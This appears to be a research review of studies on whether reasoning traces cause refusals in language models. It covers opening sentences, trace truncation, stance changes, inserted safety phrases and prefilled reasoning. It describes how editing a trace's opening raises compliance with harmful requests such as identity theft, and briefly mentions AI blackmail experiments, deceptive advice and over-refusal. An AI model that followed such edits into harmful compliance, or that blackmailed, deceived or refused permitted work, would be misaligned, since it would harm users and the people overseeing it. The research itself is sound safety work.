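Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested the first sentence on its own. They took opening sentences that the Llama model had written and had it complete the trace and answer 15 times from each one. They repeated this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using the Llama model's sentences. The table gives mean scores for the identity-theft request, where 0 is refusal and 1 is full compliance.

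| How the trace opens, after "Okay, so" | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to…" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "I came across this really concerning question where someone is asking…" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone…" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone could…" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might…" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

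The Llama model refused in all 15 runs with the first opening and complied almost every time with the last. Neither opening mentions a policy or gives a reason to refuse. The only opening that judges the request, calling it "really concerning", led to no more refusals than the plain statement that someone was asking.

The study's other examples suggest that the score depends on whether the opening presents the task as someone else's request or as the model's own. The study prints 28 openings in all, for six prompts. Nine report that someone, or "the user", is asking for something. The Llama model's mean score was 0.00 after eight of these and 0.07 after the ninth. Fourteen openings treat the task as the model's own, with phrases such as "I need to create", and their scores average 0.75. The remaining five mention a request or a person to be helped but don't report what that person asked,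 and their scores range from 0.00 to 0.39.

Describing a request as someone else's may lead the model to reason about who is asking and why, while adopting the task may lead it straight to a solution. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the fourteen scores range from 0.18 to 0.99. On a request about stealing personal information, two otherwise identical sentences scored 0.86 with "how someone might steal" and 0.48 with "how to steal". Each was run 15 times, so some of the gap may be chance.

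On these prompts, changing one sentence at the start of the trace changed whether the model refused the same request, so the trace is not merely a post-hoc justification. It affected refusal before any policy analysis began. If the model goes on to write such an analysis, its conclusion is largely predictable from that opening sentence, even though the sentence contains no argument.

### Whether the opening works through the later argument

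The policy analysis could still be part of how the opening affects refusal. Starting with "someone is asking me how to" might lead the model to analyze the rules, and that analysis might then lead it to refuse. The experiment can't rule this out because the model generated everything after the first sentence itself.

An experiment on mathematics shows how to separate these possibilities. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied why distilled models reason for longer when a trace begins with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it begins with "To" or "First". They took the first 200 tokens of a trace, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. The other 199 tokens stayed the same, so the new word couldn't affect the continuation by changing them.

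Changing the first word of the trace had a large effect on how much reasoning followed. On school-level word problems, the Llama model had an average of 1,348 tokens of reasoning left when the trace began with "Okay" or "Alright". Substituting "To" reduced this to 683, and "First" reduced it to 666. Accuracy fell only from 89.0% to about 86%, so the edit hadn't simply broken the reasoning.

Liu and colleagues traced much of the first token's effect on trace length to a few later positions where the model's choice of next token was especially sensitive to that first token. When they stopped the model from using the first token at those positions, the difference in length between traces beginning with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%, depending on the model and the dataset.

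An experimenter could make the same substitution in a trace that ends in refusal, keeping the complete policy analysis and changing only the sentence before it, from "someone is asking me how to" to "I'm trying to figure out how someone might". If the model then complied, that would show that the opening can override the analysis. If it still refused, the opening probably affects refusal by determining which analysis the model writes.

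### Where the associations come from

The openings had broadly similar effects in both distilled DeepSeek models. The Qwen model's mean score never exceeded 0.15 after any of the nine openings that report someone's request, and it averaged 0.88 across the fourteen that adopt the task. The models have different base models but learned to reason from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both inherited the link between certain openings and refusal from its traces. They didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself or try the Qwen model's openings on the Llama model.

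Training text can teach a model to associate an opening word with a way of responding. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B as a base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Many of the reasoning traces in its training data begin with "Okay", and making the model start that way improved its mathematics. The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of the data and retrained the model. When made to start with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of problems on a standard benchmark, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data. Starting with "Okay" gave 38.3%. The word's meaning evidently mattered little. An opening could come to trigger refusal in the same way, though this experiment tested only reasoning.

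### The first word

All 28 openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues print begin with "Okay" or "Alright", whether the model goes on to refuse or comply. Yang, Yu and colleagues argue in *First Token Matters* (2026) that opening this way weakens safety. A chat model without a reasoning trace often starts a refusal with "I", as in "I'm sorry". When Yang, Yu and colleagues converted the activations in a reasoning model's final layer into probabilities for the next word, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, which left almost no probability for any word that might begin a refusal.

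They also measured an internal refusal signal in three distilled DeepSeek models and in ordinary chat models from the same families. On harmful prompts, the signals in each pair were partly aligned while the models processed the request. The signals separated at the first generated token, where the reasoning model's signal fell. The gap widened by 189% of the average signal strength in the Llama pair, 100% in the larger Qwen pair and 20% in the smaller Qwen pair.

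This comparison is hard to interpret because at that point the chat model is already writing an apology to the user, while the reasoning model is only starting its trace. The weaker refusal signal might just reflect this difference in task. The signal fell similarly on harmless prompts in the Llama-based reasoning model. "Okay" also replaced the refusal words even in traces that ended in refusal, so opening with "Okay" can't explain why the model refuses some requests and fulfils others.

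Replacing the word a model usually starts its trace with changes how often the model refuses. Yang and colleagues made the traces begin with safety phrases one to eight tokens long. The single word "Safety" cut the Llama model's harmful-compliance rate from 37.4% to 4.5% and the smaller Qwen model's from 49.2% to 20.1%. The longest phrase, "Let's think about safety first", lowered the rates less, to 10.5% and 24.6%.

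That phrase comes from *SAFEPATH*, in which Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same two models to begin their traces with it on harmful prompts and left the rest of the trace untrained. Harmful compliance on the same benchmark fell from 37.3% to zero in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 10.4% in the Qwen model.

The word "safety" names a topic but gives no reason to refuse. It may prompt the model to reason more carefully, but it also made the models more cautious even with harmless requests. When Yang and colleagues forced the models to use the eight-token phrase, the over-refusal rate rose from 5.2% to 22.4% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the Qwen model, increases that better judgement alone would not have produced.

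Their experiment with prefixes of different lengths had no neutral prefix for comparison, so part of the effect could come from losing "Okay" rather than from gaining "Safety". A related result suggests that the safety wording matters. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) inserted short phrases into the traces of models that accept images and text whenever a monitor judged the reasoning unsafe. "Wait, think safely" brought the reasoning back above their safety threshold, while "Wait, think again" did not. Correcting only the first one to three steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the output safe.

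An opening can also reduce both kinds of error, answering unsafe requests and refusing safe ones. Wang and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them, varying only the text before the word "Okay".

| How the response begins | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed opening | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
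| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay," after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

After the blank line, the model tended to write a trace like a reasoning model's. In one example, it noted that the user was asking how to commit a massacre and called this a "serious and illegal question". After a space instead, it addressed the user directly and started giving instructions. The blank line seems to have led the model to examine the request, and its decisions improved on both safe and unsafe requests, as we would expect if examining the request helped. The result did not carry over to the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, which refused unsafe requests less often when "Okay" came after a blank line.

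## What the rest of the trace changes

The policy analysis in a reasoning trace usually comes after the opening sentence. Ri and colleagues tested whether this later text affects the outcome, and concluded that a model mostly completes what the start of its trace began and seldom revises it. Their experiments support this for many prompts, but the later text may matter more than their conclusion suggests.

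### Cutting the trace short

For each prompt, the researchers had a model write eight traces. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, kept the full version as well, and sampled eight final answers from every prefix. To measure how much the answers from a prefix disagree, they used

continuation variance = average over traces of 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the eight answers that refuse. The value for one prefix is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. With seven refusals and one compliant answer, it is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. A model that tossed a fair coin for each answer would average 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often don't split exactly four and four.

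All four models averaged below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and lower with longer prefixes. A prefix scores at least 0.44 if even one of its eight answers differs from the rest, so an average below 0.2 means that more than half of the prefixes led to eight refusals or eight compliant answers.

Ri and colleagues made the model answer immediately after the cut, as a note in their appendix makes clear, so this is a truncation experiment rather than a resampling one. Their term for these answers, "continuations", wrongly suggests that the model went on reasoning.

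A model can answer consistently at an early cut and still change its answer later in the trace. Suppose it complies in all eight answers at the 20% cut and refuses in all eight after the full trace. The continuation variance is 0 at both points, even though the last 80% of the trace reversed the outcome. Comparing q at the two points within the same trace would detect such reversals.

The researchers do report how overall error rates vary with prefix length. In most of the models, longer prefixes led to more compliance with both harmful and harmless requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, they led to more refusals of both. The later text therefore changed some outcomes, possibly more than the change in overall rates suggests, since reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point, by blocking the token that closes the trace, had little further effect.

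Yin, Leong and colleagues found a related pattern in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025). They used a probe to estimate how strongly a model leaned towards refusal at each point in its trace. In models that did badly on safety benchmarks, the estimate stayed high for most of the trace and dropped sharply just before the answer. These models refused more often when the researchers cut the trace short and made them answer, so the later reasoning evidently led them to comply. Models that did better on the benchmarks showed little or no drop.

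### Answering without a trace

Ri and colleagues also compared answers given after a full trace with answers given without one. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each condition and labelled the prompt "refused" if more than half of those answers were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label in both conditions, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful.

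No model improved on both error rates. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Majority labels can miss smaller improvements, since a prompt that goes from 2 to 15 refusals out of 32 keeps its label. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis counting every shift in the refusal rate and found much the same pattern, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

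The results suggest that the trace makes the model generally more willing or less willing to help. Removing the trace changed the usual outcome on up to 30% of prompts, which wouldn't happen if it only justified a decision the model had already made. If the trace improved the model's judgement, it would have lowered both error rates. However, a model trained to reason before it answers may behave oddly without a trace, so the comparison may not isolate what the reasoning contributes.

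The direction of the effect differs in other comparisons. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier. Mid-sized models refused more often and gave less usable harmful advice when they reasoned. The comparison doesn't show whether those models also refused more harmless requests, so the extra refusals may not reflect better judgement.

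*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, alongside Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Switching reasoning on or off changed each model's refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts by at most 1.5 percentage points, or three prompts. This is a net figure, so more responses could have changed, with changes in opposite directions cancelling out. Many of the prompts may also have been too easy for reasoning to make a difference.

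### Telling deployed models not to reason

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, describes an attempt to suppress reasoning in seven models available through commercial services by adding an instruction to answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers scored each model by its refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on 100 harmless ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0.

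| Model | Normal score | Score when told not to reason | Change | Stopped writing a trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.23 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.02 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.77 | 0.55 | −0.22 | No |
| QwQ 32B | 0.69 | 0.67 | −0.02 | No |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.48 | 0.31 | −0.17 | No |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.53 | 0.22 | −0.31 | No |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.28 | No |

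Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the instruction. The researchers tentatively infer that o4-mini's decisions depend on its reasoning, while Gemini's reasoning is post hoc. The inference is weaker for o4-mini because four of the other five models also scored 0.17 to 0.31 lower, even though they kept writing traces, and o4-mini's loss was no larger than theirs. The instruction itself seems to make models judge requests less well, perhaps by shortening their reasoning or discouraging caution. Gemini's result is easier to interpret because its score barely changed without a trace, but it comes from a single run.

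The same researchers used a language model to sort 2,844 ordinary traces by how much deliberation they contained. When the reasoning model treated whether to refuse as an open question, it was right on 81% of both harmful and harmless prompts. When it assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious, it was right on 97% of harmless prompts but only 61% of harmful ones. The researchers consider the second pattern dangerous because the errors fall mostly on harmful requests.

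By the study's measure, however, the two kinds of trace score almost the same. With deliberative traces, models refused 81% of harmful prompts and 19% of harmless ones, a difference of 62 percentage points. With the other traces, they refused 61% and 3%, a difference of 58 points. Deliberation was associated with more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, but only slightly better discrimination between them. Models may deliberate more on difficult requests, in which case this comparison would understate how much deliberation helps.

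### How reasoning can matter without its argument

An experiment on honesty shows how reasoning might change a model's choices by some means other than the arguments in that reasoning. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty requires the user to give something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's work, and the user would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. Models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first than when they had to choose at once, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

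The researchers then took traces from Gemma 3 27B, cut them off just before the choice appeared, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only about 53% of the deceptive ones, which is close to guessing. Many traces read like even-handed lists of pros and cons.

Yuan and colleagues think that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. When they reworded a dilemma or sampled a new trace, deceptive recommendations often became honest, but the reverse was rare. Writing more text may similarly move the model towards its usual answer, whatever the text argues.

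A similar drift could explain the results on refusal. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, which complies with most requests, comply more, and it made GPT-OSS-20B, which refuses readily, refuse more. This is only a guess, and the baseline rates don't test it independently, because Ri and colleagues measured them with reasoning switched on.

### When a trace changes its mind

A trace may contain an argument that a request is dangerous, followed by an argument that the user probably has a legitimate purpose. If the policy analysis determines the outcome, that shift should change the probability of refusal. Ri and colleagues tested this on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, with four traces per prompt from each model.

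Three other language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) labelled each sentence as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance, and the researchers used the majority label. In a check on 436 traces, all three models agreed on 64.4% of the text segments and gave three different labels to 1.3%. A stance change is a switch from one leaning to the other within a trace.

For each change, the researchers cut the trace in two places: after the last sentence with the old stance and after the last sentence with the new one. They sampled 100 final answers from each prefix, again without letting the model reason further. The effect of the change is

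shift = s × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before)

where s is +1 if the trace turned towards refusal and −1 if it turned towards compliance. Suppose a trace turns towards refusal and the refusal rate rises from 30% to 80%. The shift is +0.5, so the outcome moved the way the text did. If the trace turns towards compliance and the refusal rate only falls from 98% to 97%, the shift is just +0.01.

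Ri and colleagues call the outcome "locked" if the refusal rate before the change was at most 5% or at least 95%. They call the change "meaningful" if its effect was statistically significant and "performative" if it wasn't.

Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a stance change, depending on the model. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no significant effect, and about 74% came when the outcome was already locked. Changes that did have a significant effect moved the outcome in the stated direction 87% to 98% of the time. The average counts per trace differed considerably between models.

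| Model | Stance changes per trace | Significant changes per trace | Share of changes that were significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B changed its stance least often, but its changes were the most likely to affect its response. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, which may have given its reasoning more influence on its responses, but the models differ in many other ways.

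Stance changes also tend to cluster in the same traces. At most 34% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained one, so those traces must have averaged at least 3.5 changes each. If a trace contains four changes and only the last affects the outcome, it adds three performative changes and one meaningful one to the count. The share of performative changes therefore overstates how often a trace's wavering as a whole had no effect.

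This is good evidence that much of the apparent deliberation has no effect on the answer at the point where it appears. It is weaker evidence that the decision came before the trace, because earlier sentences in the trace may have settled the outcome. Some effects were also limited by how high the refusal rate already was. If 98% of answers already refuse when the trace turns towards refusal, the rate can rise by only two points. Even where the outcome was still open, a modest effect could go undetected. With 100 answers on each side of a change, a refusal rate of 50% would have to move by about 14 points to be statistically significant by the usual test.

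The analysis also leaves out the 66% to 85% of traces in which the model never changed stance. These include traces in which it cites a rule, applies it and refuses, as in the drug-laboratory example. Studying stance changes can't show whether the model needed that reasoning to refuse.

### Why two studies seem to disagree

Ri and colleagues present thinking as largely post-hoc rationalization, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the choice of trace strongly affects refusal. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. Continuation variance after a full trace measures nearly the same thing as the standard deviation given the trace, and both studies found it to be low, meaning that a model's answers mostly agree once it has written its trace.

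Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how much outcomes vary between traces for the same prompt. In terms of Ri and colleagues' measure, with Q as the refusal rate over all the traces for a prompt,

4Q(1 − Q) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × variance of q between traces

The left side is the total variation in the outcome. The first term on the right is the continuation variance, and the last term is what the choice of trace contributes. Suppose a model always refuses after four of its eight traces and always complies after the other four. The continuation variance is 0, but Q is 0.5, so the total is 1 and all of it comes from the choice of trace. If the model always refuses after all eight, every term is 0. Ri and colleagues report only the continuation variance, which is 0 in both cases, so their result can't show whether the prompt or the first fifth of the trace settles the outcome.

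Prompt selection explains only part of the apparent conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues limited their analysis to prompts with divided outcomes only when locating the decision within the trace. Their evidence that the choice of trace matters comes from all their prompts.

An average over all prompts could easily hide the gradual settling they found in GPT-OSS-20B. Suppose that after a fifth of the trace, a tenth of prompts are still completely undecided, with a continuation variance of 0.875, and the rest are settled. A tenth is about the most that could have met their threshold for that model. The average variance would then be about 0.09, well below the 0.2 that Ri and colleagues report.

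After the cut, Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model finish its trace, while Ri and colleagues made it answer at once. With the same prefix, whether the model will refuse could therefore look undecided by the first method and decided by the second. Running both procedures on the same prompts would show how often this happens.

### Whether difficulty explains the difference

Reasoning plausibly matters mainly on difficult requests, where the model can't tell at once what to do. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) appears to test this idea. It uses a method called Concept Walk to study how Qwen3-4B handles requests for music playlists, some of them hateful or harmful.

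Concept Walk tracks a concept in a model's activations as the model reasons. The researchers averaged the activations over unsafe prompts and over matched safe prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as a "safety" direction. They then averaged the activations over each step of the trace and measured how closely each average aligned with that direction. Close alignment means that the model's internal state during that step resembles its state when it reads an unsafe request.

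The researchers also inserted a flawed step near the middle of each trace and let the model continue. For harmless requests, this step was a claim that the request was a violation and the model should not answer it. They called a case "hard" if the insertion changed the final outcome and "easy" if it didn't. After the insertion, alignment with the safety direction shifted and stayed shifted for many steps in hard cases, but soon returned to its earlier course in easy ones.

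In one of the hard cases, a request for classic rock tunes, the model repeatedly generated instructions not to answer after the inserted step. At one point it gave the reason that "the initial instruction says not to answer", although the user had given no such instruction. In one of the easy cases, a request for a bar-crawl playlist, the model rechecked the request, found nothing wrong with it and continued choosing songs.

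"Hard" here means only that the insertion changed the outcome, so the experiment can't show that difficulty makes reasoning matter. A request for classic rock, for example, is no harder to judge than one for a bar crawl. The researchers also excluded every request that the model misclassified, which probably removed many of the difficult ones. An independent test would rate the difficulty of each request before the insertion, perhaps by how often people disagree about it.

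The activations add less evidence than they seem to. The researchers chose the safety direction from several candidates by picking the one whose removal best suppressed refusals, and they acknowledge that it may partly represent refusal itself. If a trace keeps repeating that the model should not answer, we would expect such a signal to stay high whether or not it affects the decision. The experiment does show that the same kind of inserted verdict can redirect the rest of the reasoning on one harmless request and have no lasting effect on another.

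### Unused steps in mathematical reasoning

Much of the reasoning that models write in mathematics also has little effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in a single step of a trace, made the model answer at once, and measured how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Their score for a step is the average size of the two effects:

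score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The second condition matters because a correct check may be unnecessary when the earlier working is sound but can correct the answer when it isn't. The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average.

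On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps was removed. The steps that mattered were scattered through the traces but tended to come later, whereas the early part of a trace often matters most for refusal. A model can refuse without first working through the problem, as it usually must to reach a numerical answer.

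Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* that models often keep writing reasoning steps after their internal state has settled on an answer. These steps made up 58% of the cases in which the written reasoning did not match the internal state. Replacing their text left accuracy essentially unchanged.

Harder problems don't reliably make the written steps more important. In a summary of an earlier version of their work, Zhao and colleagues report many decorative steps even on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Li, Yang and colleagues found that the written reasoning was often least synchronized with the model's internal state on the tasks where reasoning raised accuracy most. But Boppana and colleagues found that the two progressed more closely together on difficult science questions. A difficult request could therefore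 make the trace as a whole more important while most of its sentences still have no measurable effect.

The scoring method doesn't transfer directly to refusals, because a policy analysis seldom contains numbers to alter. An equivalent test would alter the rule cited in a trace, or the fact the rule is applied to, and measure whether the probability of refusal changed.

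## What happens when other reasoning is inserted

Researchers have mostly made cruder edits to safety reasoning than changing the rule a model cites. Some replace the beginning of a trace with another model's reasoning, and others add a sentence about safety. Both kinds of edit often change the final answer, so the trace can affect the outcome. It is harder to tell whether the argument in the trace matters, because these edits also change the trace's framing, tone and verdict.

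### Starting from another model's reasoning

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made reasoning models continue from text that a different model had written. They used five distilled DeepSeek models and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was trained on different data. Of the distilled models, the one with 1.5 billion parameters was the least safe and the one with 32 billion was the safest. For each of the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, the researchers took the first 200 words of a trace by one of these two models and had another model finish the trace and answer. GPT-4o judged whether the answer was safe.

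The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Model that continues the trace | Nothing inserted | Opening by the 1.5B model | Opening by the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
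| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

The 32B model's score fell by half when it started from the weakest model's reasoning, and the 1.5B model's score more than tripled when it started from the safest model's. Both models scored about the same as usual when they continued from the openings of their own reasoning, so inserting text can't by itself explain these changes.

Peng and colleagues report that safety fell by 36.4% with the unsafe openings and rose by 91.7% with the safer ones. Both figures are averages of relative changes in the four other distilled models, and the smallest model accounts for most of the second. Its score rose by 265% because it started so low, while the other three rose by 77%, 23% and 2%. In percentage points, the average fall was 21 and the average rise was 20, so the two effects are almost equal.

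In all ten transplants between different models, the resulting score fell between the usual scores of the model that wrote the opening and the model that continued it. This explains why Qwen3-4B became less safe with either opening. It normally gave safe answers 95.2% of the time, so even an opening from the safest distilled model, which scored 72.2%, lowered its score.

The model that continues the trace still has a large influence. After openings by the 1.5B model, the share of safe answers ranged from 13.3% to 76.7% across the models that continued them, even though every model received the same prompts and the same 200 words. Ri and colleagues found that outcomes rarely change after the first fifth of a trace, but they tested models on prefixes the models had written themselves. The outcome may be more likely to change after an opening the model would seldom have written, which could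 explain the difference.

Two hundred words can include a restatement of the request, a verdict on it and perhaps the start of an answer, so we can't tell from the experiment which part had the effect. Flawed openings also led to more refusals of harmless requests and more mistakes in mathematics. Peng and colleagues then trained models to recover from such openings.

### Adding a sentence about safety

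Much shorter insertions can also change how often a model refuses. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) started the trace with the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." It tested distilled DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?"

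Without the sentence, the models fulfilled nearly all the safe requests but refused fewer than 20% of the unsafe ones. With it, the refusal rate for unsafe requests was about 40 percentage points higher. Compliance with safe requests fell by less than 2 points in the two larger models and by more in the smallest.

The sentence mentions neither the request nor any rule, so it gave the models no argument for refusing, though it may have led them to write one. Inserting it in the middle of the trace or near the end worked less well. The researchers suggest that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it runs, which fits the other evidence that the early part of a trace matters most.

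A general shift towards caution, rather than better judgement, could also produce a large gain in safety with so little loss of compliance on safe requests. Suppose a model gives each request a risk score and refuses those above some threshold. Unsafe requests are spread evenly between 4 and 8, and safe ones between 0 and 4. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 4 makes the model refuse all the unsafe requests instead of a quarter of them while still fulfilling every safe one, even though its ability to tell them apart hasn't changed. If the scores overlapped, refusing every unsafe request would also mean refusing some safe ones. In the same study, a longer and more detailed safety text produced more refusals of unsafe requests but also reduced compliance with safe ones.

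Ri and colleagues used prompts with more overlap to test three methods that act on the trace while the model is running:

- SafePath puts "Let's think about safety first" at the start. Ri and colleagues used it without the training that Jeung and colleagues added.
- SafeRemind adds a sentence when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next word. The sentence tells the model to think again and asks whether the request involves harmful content. It can appear up to three times.
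- PSR pauses every 32 tokens and asks the model whether the text so far is harmful. If the model answers yes, the software deletes the latest 32 tokens and the model writes a replacement. The question itself never stays in the trace.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the harmful-compliance rate and the second is the over-refusal rate, both in percent.

| Model | No intervention | SafePath | SafeRemind | PSR |
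|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 38.0 / 43.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 32.7 / 70.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 29.8 / 42.7 |

No method lowered both error rates in any model. Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods either have little effect or reduce harmful compliance while increasing over-refusal.

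That tradeoff varies by model, however. With SafePath, Olmo's harmful-compliance rate fell by 40 points and its over-refusal rate rose by 28, so the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 8 points to 20. In GPT-OSS-20B, this gap stayed at about 29 points. In Phi-4-Reasoning, it went from 14 points to −4, so the model ended up refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The harmless prompts may have looked more alarming than the disguised harmful ones, and the reminder may have made the model react more strongly to how a prompt looked.

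### Whether reminders make a model deliberate

Ri and colleagues counted stance changes in the models' traces with each method in place and found that they generally decreased, although a reminder that makes a model reconsider might increase them. Of the 24 averages they calculated, which covered all stance changes and those with a significant effect on the answer, 22 fell. With SafePath, Olmo's average number of stance changes per trace fell from 1.43 to 0.56, and its average number of significant ones fell from 0.19 to 0.03.

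Stance changes can become less frequent for reasons other than less thought. A trace that begins with safety may lean towards refusal from the start, and a model that assesses a request correctly has no reason to reverse itself. The SafeRemind result is harder to explain this way. Its inserted sentence directly prompts the model to reconsider, yet it reduced Phi-4-Reasoning's stance changes from 0.66 to 0.14 per trace, while over-refusal nearly doubled.

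So the reminders seem only to have made Phi-4-Reasoning more inclined to refuse. Olmo's judgement may have improved somewhat, since its refusals of harmful requests rose more than its refusals of harmless ones. Neither result shows that the model needed to write an argument after the reminder.

### Whether models treat foreign text differently

With any of these insertions, the model may treat the inserted text differently from its own, so even a successful insertion might not show how the model's own reasoning works.

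The best evidence for the objection comes from the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, in which sentences taken from elsewhere had far less effect than resampled ones. This was true even of sentences the same model had written in other traces, so a sentence's fit with the preceding text seems to matter more than which model wrote it.

Macar and colleagues examined the text immediately around each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, foreign sentences changed the model's plan in that text 62% to 65% of the time, depending on their source, compared with 67% for resampled sentences. Since foreign sentences hardly changed the final rate of blackmail, the models must often have returned to their original plan later.

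Resampling has weaknesses too. If a model is already heading towards an outcome, regenerating a sentence may only reword the same intention, whereas inserted text can introduce an idea that the model would almost never have reached. A resampled sentence may also contain more than the intended idea. For example, a model that expresses doubt in its own words may add an alternative plan in the same sentence, and that plan, rather than the doubt, could change the outcome.

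PSR leaves only the model's own text in the trace, so it allows a rough comparison for refusal. With Phi-4-Reasoning, PSR's error rates were within a point of SafeRemind's, and with Olmo they were fairly close, so a shift towards refusal doesn't depend on wording the model didn't write. But PSR deletes text that the model judges harmful, which itself favours refusal, and it had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B. The opening sentences that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested on the distilled Llama model are better evidence, because that model had written them itself and they still changed its decisions.

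### Whether models notice the change

Models can sometimes detect text they didn't write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), using harmless preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games, so that safety training wouldn't affect the result. They kept only questions on which a model always gave the same answer, then inserted reasoning for the other option. Outsiders can't insert text into the actual reasoning trace of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the researchers put an imitation thinking block in its visible reply.

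Opus 4.5 didn't follow the inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases. When the researchers later asked whether someone had inserted any of its text, it correctly said yes in about 35% of cases, and it never said yes when the text was all its own. In about half of the cases where it resisted the inserted reasoning, it didn't identify the text as foreign. An unfamiliar style mainly made the model more likely to notice the insertion, while a conflict with its own preference mainly made it more likely to return to its usual answer.

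If a model still refuses after someone inserts reasoning in favour of complying, that does not necessarily mean it noticed the edit. The prompt may still be causing the refusal directly, as we would expect if the reasoning trace is post hoc.

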